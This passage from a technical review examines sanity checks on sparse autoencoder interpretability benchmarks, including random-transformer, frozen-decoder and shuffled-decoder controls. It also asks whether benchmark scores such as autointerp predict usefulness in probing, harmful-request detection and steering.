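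Each SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension, activated 32 latents per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents per SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe them and judge the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing (deciding whether marked tokens fit a description).

On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while those for the noise version were near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. A subset of the experiments with a billion training tokens gave similar results. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose autointerp scores were clearly different for a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

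Loss recovered is informative only for the trained model, because a random model predicts the next token very badly whether it uses its own activations or an SAE's reconstructions.

### Why a random network has describable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The input may already be in superposition, which a random network may preserve, or the random network may itself create or amplify sparse structure. They use toy models to argue that both explanations are plausible, but do not decide between them.

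The first explanation is easy to see for a single linear layer. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$, then a random weight matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W f_j)$$

The directions have changed, but the coefficients $a_j$ are the same, so an SAE could recover the same sparse code after the layer as before it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which disturb this structure to some degree. But a transformer adds each layer's output to its input, so a token's embedding remains part of the activation at later layers.

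The size of the SAEs may explain why the gap closes in larger models. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At 64 latents per dimension, an SAE for Pythia-70M has about 33,000 latents, too few for one per token, while an SAE for Pythia-6.9B has about 262,000. The larger SAE could give every token several latents of its own, and a description like "fires on the word *bank*" is very easy to apply. Heap and colleagues similarly suspect that latents become more specific, and so easier to classify, as SAEs grow. SAE size may also explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no stable features in a random GPT-2. Their SAEs had 16,384 latents, so each seed may have grouped the tokens differently.

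To check what kind of latents the SAEs had learned, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise like this. Entropy therefore distinguishes trained from randomised models, which autointerp doesn't, but it can't serve as a quality score by itself because it was consistently high in the noise version, whose latents respond to nothing in particular.

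So autointerp did not exactly fail on the random models, since a random transformer represents little besides tokens, and a single-token latent describes that correctly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs might be faithfully interpreting this simple computation, and they first released the paper under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The experiment shows that a high autointerp score does not imply that an SAE has found something the model learned. It is less relevant to comparing two SAEs on the same trained model, which is SAEBench's purpose, although an SAE full of single-token latents could presumably win such a comparison on autointerp.

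The result may also be specific to language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that concepts in text tend to be rare, as individual words are, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork is not necessarily rare. A random network that preserves the sparse structure of its input would then preserve meaningful structure in text but not in chess.

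### SAEs with one half frozen

In their sanity checks, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. Besides the synthetic tests, they trained three kinds of control SAE on real activations:

- A Frozen Decoder SAE has random decoder directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- A Frozen Encoder SAE has random encoder directions. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
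- A Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE also starts with random decoder directions, but each may move as long as it keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The idea for the soft-frozen control came from watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, its explained variance was 0.80, against a final value of 0.86, yet most decoder directions were still close to where they started. The paper that introduced the control suggests that SAEs may lower their loss through small adjustments to random directions, without finding new ones. But the evidence covers only the first tenth of training, and a normal SAE ends up with better reconstruction than a soft-frozen one, so at least some of its directions must move beyond the control's limit later.

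Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs and their controls on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. Normal and control SAEs had the same initial weights and data order. The two fully frozen designs were each tested with two kinds of random direction. Isotropic directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Covariance-matched directions are more likely to point where the model's real activations vary most, so they contain some information about the model and aren't fully random.

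These results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160. Each cell shows the BatchTopK value, then the JumpReLU value.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 / 0.852 | 0.721 / 0.704 | 0.849 / 0.843 | 0.720 / 0.722 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 / 0.789 | 0.659 / 0.672 | 0.723 / 0.735 | 0.728 / 0.739 |
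| Frozen Decoder, isotropic | 0.430 / 0.457 | 0.669 / 0.702 | 0.768 / 0.771 | 0.562 / 0.591 |
| Frozen Decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 / 0.578 | 0.692 / 0.694 | 0.797 / 0.790 | 0.554 / 0.551 |
| Frozen Encoder, isotropic | 0.475 / 0.609 | 0.638 / 0.635 | 0.731 / 0.747 | 0.641 / 0.623 |
| Frozen Encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 / −0.017 | 0.609 / 0.652 | 0.682 / 0.720 | 0.400 / 0.423 |

They also measured autointerp scores on 200 latents per SAE. Half of the test passages activated the latent and half did not, so guessing scores 0.5. This makes it harder to score well by guessing than in SAEBench's version.

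### Do the frozen SAEs match trained ones?

The abstract's claim that the controls "match fully-trained SAEs" rests on three comparisons, with the control's score first: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The control scores come from different controls. The 0.69 is from the covariance-matched Frozen Decoder SAE, which scores only 0.554 on RAVEL, and the 0.73 is from the Soft-Frozen SAE, which scores only 0.659 on sparse probing. The 0.87 also seems to come from the Soft-Frozen SAE, although its interpretability score is 0.88 in the text of the paper. None of the controls on this layer matches the trained SAE on all three tests.

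Taking the best of five controls separately for each test also favours the controls, because chance tends to inflate the highest of several noisy scores.

The gaps between the trained and frozen SAEs look larger when scores are measured from a realistic baseline. If Karvonen and colleagues' probing baseline of 0.65 for single entries of the raw activations applies here, the trained BatchTopK SAE beats it by 0.071 at $k = 1$, the covariance-matched Frozen Decoder SAE by 0.042, and the Soft-Frozen SAE by only 0.009. On RAVEL, where a useless edit can score 0.5, the trained SAE beats that score by 0.22 and the covariance-matched Frozen Decoder SAE by 0.054, about a quarter as much.

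Still, some controls do match trained SAEs on single-latent probing ($k = 1$). With JumpReLU, the isotropic Frozen Decoder SAE scores 0.702 and the trained SAE 0.704. With BatchTopK at an L0 of 225, both score 0.70. These SAEs can't be distinguished at $k = 1$ alone, but at $k = 5$ every control on this layer scores at least 0.05 below the trained SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the controls' probing scores to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance. The Frozen Encoder results don't fit this explanation very well. The test picks the best of 73,728 random projections for each task and gets an accuracy of about 0.64, no better than the best of the 2,304 raw entries. Having 32 times as many candidates doesn't seem to have helped, though setting a latent to zero below its threshold also discards information that a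 raw entry keeps.

In a revised version of the paper, they tested the differences for statistical significance with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that they are equally noisy. Five controls, two SAE types and three layers make 30 comparisons per score. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on RAVEL. They seem to have tested probing only at $k = 1$, where the gaps were smaller than at $k = 5$.

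The comparisons that were not significant don't establish equality, because three training seeds per SAE are too few to rule out large differences. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.766 on single-latent probing with a standard deviation of 0.039, and the isotropic Frozen Decoder SAE scored 0.709 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The standard error of the difference is

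$$\sqrt{\frac{0.039^2 + 0.012^2}{3}} \approx 0.024$$

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.057 is about −0.03 to 0.14. Training might add nothing, or more than the trained Gemma SAE's entire advantage over raw activations. To support the word "match", Korznikov and colleagues would have needed to specify how small a difference counts as none and show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

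The RAVEL counts are also hard to interpret because, of the three settings, the trained SAEs edit well enough for a meaningful comparison only on layer 12. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs score 0.51 and all the controls score between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama, the trained SAEs score about 0.53, but a control that failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, still scores 0.485. When trained SAEs do so little better than a broken one, similar scores don't show that random directions are good for editing, and a statistically significant gap of 0.03 doesn't show much either.

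Korznikov and colleagues changed their conclusion between versions. The February 2026 abstract ends by claiming that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", although the end of the same version says that this is not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm. The revised version concludes that high scores on the metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The control experiments support this second conclusion much better, because a good score for a poor SAE reveals a flaw in the metric but leaves open whether the normal SAE is good or bad.

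### What a soft-frozen direction can still learn

The Soft-Frozen SAE equals or slightly beats the trained SAE on RAVEL at layer 12, which makes it the hardest control for defenders of RAVEL to explain. However, it is a poor SAE only if its directions are still essentially random.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that they are. For a latent to point exactly along a given feature, the feature has to lie within the region that the latent can reach, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. They bound the chance that any of the $m$ latents in $n$ dimensions starts that close:

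$$P \le m\, e^{-n\tau^2/2} = 73{,}728 \times e^{-2304 \times 0.64/2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-316}$$

Exact alignment is therefore out of the question, but a latent can get fairly close to a feature without any luck. Take a starting direction $r$ and a feature $f$ at right angles to it, both of length one. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

also has length one. Its cosine similarity with $r$ is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine similarity with $f$ is 0.6. If the feature has some similarity $c$ with the starting direction to begin with, the best the latent can do is

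$$0.8\,c + 0.6\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

With 73,728 random starts in 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature has a $c$ of about 0.10, which allows a final similarity of up to 0.68. This is about seven times the chance level of 0.10 and just below the 0.7 at which Paulo and Belrose count two features as shared. In Chanin's synthetic tests, normally trained SAEs had an average similarity of 0.56 to 0.79 with the true features they were matched to, so a soft-frozen SAE that moved as far toward the true features as its constraint allows would fall within the same range.

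Several latents can also represent a feature together. One latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature $f$ can capture only 0.6² = 36% of its squared length. But if ten such latents with different random starts fire equally, their sum contains 10 × 0.6 = 6 units of $f$, while their random parts mostly cancel and leave about 0.8 × √10 ≈ 2.5 units of noise. The sum has a cosine similarity of 6/√(6² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.92 with $f$ and can capture 85% of its squared length. The Soft-Frozen SAE has 160 latents active on a typical token, so it could easily combine latents in this way.

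A latent of this kind would also do well on RAVEL. Its encoder can learn as usual, so the latent can still fire at the right times. When the test copies the latent's value from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the activation changes by 0.6 units along the feature for every 0.8 units along a random direction. The random part may have little effect on the model, because in 2,304 dimensions a random direction has a typical cosine similarity of only 0.02 with any particular direction the model uses.

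The soft-frozen directions may have moved towards useful features. Korznikov and colleagues don't report whether they did, but they could easily check. Each Soft-Frozen SAE began with the same weights as a fully trained one, so latent 5 in one can be compared with latent 5 in the other. If matching latents moved in the same direction from their shared starting point, the soft-frozen SAE has learned a rough version of the normal dictionary and is a weak control. If they moved in unrelated directions, RAVEL does give good scores to a nearly random dictionary.

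Either way, the result shows that RAVEL is not very sensitive to the exact direction of a latent. A latent can be 47 to 53 degrees away from the feature it stands for (a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.6) without lowering the SAE's score on this test, although an error of that size is serious for a researcher who wants to read the model's features from the decoder.

### A shuffled decoder and a wholly random SAE

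Chanin built two controls for the audit of SAEBench and scored them on all six tests. He started from the Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For the first control, he shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent fires as before but writes another latent's direction. For the second, he replaced all the weights with random ones and gave every latent the same firing threshold, chosen so that an average of 124.5 latents were active, close to the original's 124.7.

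He scored each SAE with three seeds, using fewer datasets for sparse probing and SCR and only 200 latents for autointerp, so the values differ from those in his noise study. The sae-probes value also differs (0.881 here, 0.806 in the noise study), although he doesn't mention changing that test. The table gives averages and standard deviations, with probing at $k = 5$ and SCR and TPP at top-10.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
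|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| SCR | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| TPP | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |

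As expected, shuffling the decoder does not change the scores on the two probing tests or autointerp, because none of them uses the decoder. An SAE with every decoder direction attached to the wrong latent would score the same on all three as the original SAE.

SCR falls to zero because switching off a latent now subtracts a direction unrelated to the concept, so the probe's predictions hardly change. TPP also drops, from 0.046 to 0.004, but this drop would not be significant in a Welch test. The original SAE's TPP score at top-10 is low and noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.029 across its three runs, which leaves little room for a fall. Chanin's claim that all three decoder-dependent scores crash well outside the noise is therefore too strong for TPP.

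On RAVEL, both controls score about 0.29, well below the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would score. RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, so a scrambled decoder replaces the representation of "Paris" with one the model can't use, and the model then gets the unedited facts wrong as well.

The random SAE scores lower than the original on all six tests, clearly so on all but TPP. But it still reaches 0.744 on sparse probing, where its margin over guessing is two thirds of the original's. Chanin warns that a casual user might mistake such a score for a sign of a weak but meaningful SAE. Much of the score can be explained by the tasks. Texts in French and English, or biographies of nurses and professors, produce average activations that differ along many directions, so some random projections will pick up the difference, and the test uses the best five for each task.

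The random SAE's autointerp score of 0.694 is below the 0.71 that a judge can get by always answering "no", so it may not reflect any understanding.

### Why the results are compatible

Korznikov and colleagues report that random SAEs nearly match trained ones, while Chanin reports that a random SAE fails every test. They mean different things by "random". In Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs, one half is random, but the other half is trained for 500 million tokens and can compensate. In Chanin's random SAE, only a single threshold is learned.

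| Control | Encoder | Decoder | Probing and autointerp | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random transformer | Trained | Trained | Autointerp similar in larger models | Not applicable |
| Frozen Decoder | Trained | Random | Probing slightly to moderately lower | Much lower |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Trained | Close to random start | Autointerp similar, probing lower | Same |
| Frozen Encoder | Random | Trained | Clearly lower | Lower |
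| Shuffled decoder | Trained | Trained, wrong order | Same | Collapses |
| Random SAE | Random | Random | Clearly lower | Collapses |

Scores on tests that use only the encoder depend mostly on whether the encoder was trained. The Frozen Encoder SAE and Chanin's random SAE both have random encoders, and their accuracies at $k = 5$ are almost the same despite different dictionary sizes and datasets. The isotropic versions of the Frozen Encoder SAE score 0.731 and 0.747, and Chanin's random SAE scores 0.744. Trained SAEs score around 0.85 in both studies. Autointerp scores follow the same pattern. With a random encoder, only about 30% of BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7, but the Soft-Frozen SAE, whose encoder was trained, had an average score nearly as high as the normal SAE's.

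So a Frozen Decoder SAE's good score on sparse probing shows that an encoder can learn to fire on recognisable concepts even if the decoder directions are meaningless, not that random features pass the test. The Soft-Frozen SAE is an exception. Its encoder was free to learn, but at $k = 5$ its probing score on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was as low as the Frozen Encoder SAE's. It did better on the other two layers. Nobody has explained the low score on layer 12, and it would be odd if more freedom in the decoder made an encoder worse. Perhaps a concept spread over many latents, as in the calculation with ten latents above, is harder to detect from only a few of them.

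The controls that score badly on RAVEL all reconstruct badly too, and on this test poor reconstruction alone could lower their scores. The BatchTopK results suggest that the directions matter as well. The isotropic Frozen Encoder SAE, which has a trained decoder, explains less variance than the covariance-matched Frozen Decoder SAE (0.475 against 0.570) but scores higher on RAVEL (0.641 against 0.554).

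SCR and TPP have so far been tested only on the easier controls. Chanin's shuffled and random SAEs are so damaged that explained variance alone would have identified them. Korznikov and colleagues used controls that keep much of their reconstruction quality, but didn't run either metric. A Frozen Decoder SAE would be a harder test for both. Its trained encoder produces sensible activations, and both metrics add the reconstruction error back, so the random decoder directions would be the main fault left to detect.

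## Whether benchmark scores predict practical usefulness

A benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has criterion validity if SAEs with higher scores do better at real tasks, such as detecting harmful requests. An engineer could then choose an SAE by its score without knowing whether it had found the model's true features.

Most research on the usefulness of SAEs tests whether they beat simpler methods, and they can fail that test even if benchmark scores correctly predict which SAEs are more useful. Suppose three SAEs score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 on a benchmark and reach accuracies of 0.85, 0.88 and 0.91 on a real task, while a simple classifier reaches 0.95. The benchmark ranks the SAEs in the right order, but the classifier is a better choice for this task than any of them. Comparisons with simpler methods can show whether SAEs are worth using, but testing the benchmark requires checking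 whether SAEs with higher scores do better on real tasks than SAEs with lower scores.

### Probing with scarce, noisy or shifted data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs offer a practical advantage in probing. They expected SAEs to help most when data is poor, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They assembled the 113 datasets that sae-probes uses, and ran most of their experiments on Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope SAEs of up to a million latents.

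Their SAE probe selects latents the same way sparse probing does, but uses 16 or 128 of them. The five baselines, which use the raw activations, are logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

The researchers simulated a practitioner who, for each dataset, picks the method with the highest AUC on validation data and then measures its AUC on test data. They did this because trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test result would have favoured the SAEs by chance. They compared the practitioner's results with and without SAE probes among her options.

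With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes were selected for up to 40 datasets in these tests, but they did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. To test label noise, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this also corrupts the validation data, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage for the SAE.

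Logistic regression also did better on eight datasets whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples. In one, the task was to recognise sentences containing "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. A sparse probing test in English would have given this latent an almost perfect score.

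An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's maximum over the whole text instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues made this change on 60 of the datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe this as part of a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had found a strong baseline.

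### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting whether a user's request is meant to cause harm, a task with obvious safety value. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful and harmless requests from two public datasets, some disguised with jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's safety training). A further 3,850 test examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks absent from training.

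A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. With around 20 latents, SAE probes were nearly perfect on the training and validation data but still clearly worse on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

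Some of the gap comes from what the SAEs fail to reconstruct. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations, the probe's AUC dropped by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the shifted data. An evaluation on familiar data alone would therefore have shown almost none of the harm from the missing information.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so the experiment could show whether SAEs matched it but not whether they could do visibly better. The researchers also became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts, in which case an SAE could find every true feature and still do worse than the probe. The result is therefore good evidence against using current SAEs for this task, but weak evidence that their features are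 wrong.

The team gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this experiment as one of several reasons. Other groups had reported failures in probing, unlearning and steering, and the few successes against proper baselines were in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for exploring unexplained failures.

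### Steering a model's output

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, usually to make it talk about some concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods, both at steering and at detecting concepts in text. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions, and a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads as fluent English ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

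$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. A method has to steer strongly enough for the concept to appear, but not so strongly that it ruins the text.

SAEs had an average AUC of 0.695 on detection. A simpler method, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, reached 0.942. On steering, SAEs scored 0.165, while prompting scored 0.894. Wu and colleagues also chose each concept's latent using labelled examples instead of its automatic description. This raised the detection AUC to 0.917, so most of the detection failure came from using the wrong latent. The steering score didn't improve, at 0.157.

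Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that SAEs can steer much better when latents are selected and labelled differently. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post by topic, and looked for latents that fire on posts with a given tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little direct influence on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each match. On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights, but less well than prompting.

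This doesn't fully support the paper's subtitle, which claims that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts, and didn't run LoRA on their own concepts. They did rerun prompting, and it scored clearly higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because tags like "baseball" are simpler. LoRA might have scored higher too. The procedure also selects concepts for which the SAE has a good latent, whereas an engineer who needs to steer towards a particular concept has to use whatever latent exists. This selection probably explains why labels helped here but not in AxBench, where the concepts were fixed.

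Other carefully tuned SAE methods also improve on AxBench's results without beating prompting. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes a tuned SAE that steers better than AxBench suggests but less well than a plain instruction in the system prompt. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, Xie (2025) reports that SAE steering beat the mean difference in activations on mathematical reasoning and matched it on following instructions. The SAE method steers with a single latent and reduces the steering strength from token to token.

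A typical latent still steers badly. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' public descriptions, and got results close to AxBench's. SAEBench's autointerp score also averages over random latents, so it measures how typical latents perform, while an engineer would use the few that work best.

### Discovering concepts nobody has named

In all these tests, the researcher knows which concept she wants before she uses the SAE. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a position paper, argues that this is the wrong kind of task. Someone who can label examples of a concept can train a probe for it, and has little need for an unsupervised method. SAEs are supposed to help when the researcher doesn't know the concept in advance, for example when an auditor wants to know what unexpected property of job applications influences a model's decisions. The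 paper accepts that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts, but finds that all the negative results come from such tasks.

The negative studies also used SAEs to find problems in datasets. Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated their harmful and harmless requests, found one for question marks, and realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed the data before training any probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. Kantamneni and colleagues found in the same way that, in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. Another latent led them to suspect errors in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of its labels.

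Researchers could have made some of these discoveries with simpler methods too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary classifier for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they already knew what to look for from the SAE, which makes the pattern easier to recognise. A classifier also gives only one direction per dataset, while an SAE can give several separate patterns to inspect. These cases show that SAEs may still be better at discovery even when they lose to a linear probe, but don't establish that they are.

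The argument also implies a limit on what SAEBench can measure. Sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL all start from concepts that researchers have labelled, so an SAE would not score higher on them for finding unexpected but real features. Autointerp comes closest to measuring usefulness for discovery, because it needs no list of concepts and tests whether a person could rely on a latent's description.

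### Autointerp and steering across 90 SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, directly tested whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering five SAE types, six values of L0 from 50 to 820 and three language models. They computed SAEBench's autointerp score for each SAE from 1,000 latents. Then they drew 100 of those latents at random, steered the model with each, and scored the answers as in AxBench. For each latent, they used five instructions to choose the steering strength and another five to measure the result.

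They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across all 90 SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the SAE with the higher autointerp score is also better at steering in (1 + 0.298)/2 ≈ 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

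| SAEs compared | Number | τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.22 | 0.098 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.46 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.31 | 0.017 |
| L0 ≈ 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| L0 ≈ 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.074 |
| L0 ≈ 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| L0 ≈ 320 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| L0 ≈ 520 | 15 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| L0 ≈ 820 | 15 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Researchers normally compare SAE designs at the same L0, so the lower half of the table matters more to them. The average $\tau$ over the six levels is 0.17, with a confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.36. The low average comes mainly from the levels above 200, which few researchers use, and the average for the first three levels is 0.36. Each group of 15 also mixes SAEs from three language models, although Wang and colleagues describe the groups as matched on everything but the SAE type. If one model is easier to steer and its latents are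 easier to describe, that difference would raise $\tau$ without helping anyone choose between two SAEs for the same model.

### Selecting latents for steering

Like Jørgensen and Hansen, Wang and colleagues suspected that most latents are useless for steering. To find the useful ones, they amplified one latent at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, keeping latents that caused a large change in either direction as candidates. This table gives the average steering score before and after selection, along with the result of an earlier selection method.

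| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Earlier method (output score) | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the earlier method. The table implies gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average, so they may have averaged the percentage gains of individual SAEs. They also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which tends to inflate the result. Still, selecting latents roughly doubled the scores, which is much more than keeping the best subset would be expected to add on its own.

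They then report that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after selection, with a $\tau$ of −0.069. This claim goes beyond what they measured, because the −0.069 relates autointerp to each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not to how well it steers afterwards. Suppose selection improves SAE A from 0.10 to 0.30 and SAE B from 0.20 to 0.45. B steers better both before and after, but it gains 125% while A gains 200%. If B also has the higher autointerp score, autointerp ranks the two SAEs correctly on steering both times but ranks their gains backwards. Because the gain is divided by the score before selection, anything that predicts a high starting score will tend to predict a low gain. The study therefore doesn't show whether autointerp predicts steering with well-chosen latents, although Wang and colleagues could compute this from their existing data.

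### Comparisons using other scores

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses SAEs to steer a model away from complying with jailbreaks. In an appendix comparing 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer, neither L0 nor the share of unexplained variance, the two numbers SAE designers watch most closely, consistently tracked how well an SAE balanced safety against the model's general usefulness. The paper suggests that this balance depends on whether an SAE happens to contain directions relevant to jailbreaks. A very poor reconstruction would probably still do harm, according to the paper, so the result applies only to SAEs of reasonable quality.

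Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024, using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained for SAEBench. Newer designs generally reconstruct better at a given L0. Probes trained on the newer SAEs were also slightly better when data was plentiful and balanced, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread of the results. This is consistent with SAEBench's finding on sparsity and reconstruction, but the test of usefulness here is again probing, and the same 113 datasets can't serve both as the benchmark and as independent evidence that it predicts usefulness.

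Smith and colleagues found that resetting some of an SAE's latents and then fine-tuning it on chat data made it better at detecting harmful requests, even though its autointerp score could fall below that of the original SAE. They suggest that the chat-specific latents were useful for this task but had received less training than the ones they replaced.

### What a weak correlation can mean

A $\tau$ of 0.3 could come from a strong relationship that noise partly hides. If both scores were normally distributed, it would correspond to an ordinary correlation of $\sin(\pi\tau/2) \approx 0.45$. Random errors in either score lower the observed correlation:

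$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{task}}}$$

Each $R$ is a reliability, the share of the variance between SAEs that isn't noise. For autointerp, $R_{\text{score}}$ is probably high. Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.004 between evaluation seeds, so if the 90 SAEs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, $R_{\text{score}}$ would be 1 − (0.004/0.03)² ≈ 0.98. Noise in the benchmark score could then explain almost none of the correlation's weakness.

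The steering task is noisier. Suppose 15% of an SAE's latents steer well and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average over 100 random latents then has a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85/100) ≈ 0.036, about a quarter of the average itself. If the SAEs' true steering scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, $R_{\text{task}}$ would be about 0.66 and the true correlation 0.45/√(0.98 × 0.66) ≈ 0.56. This moderately stronger correlation would still leave more than two thirds of the variance in steering unexplained. The judge also adds error. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that received a concept rating of 0 even though they matched the intended concept or came close to it.

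A narrow range of SAEs also weakens a correlation, because small real differences are harder to see against everything else that affects the task. If a score has a correlation of $r$ with usefulness across a wide range of SAEs, and a researcher examines a group whose scores vary only $u$ times as much, she should expect

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

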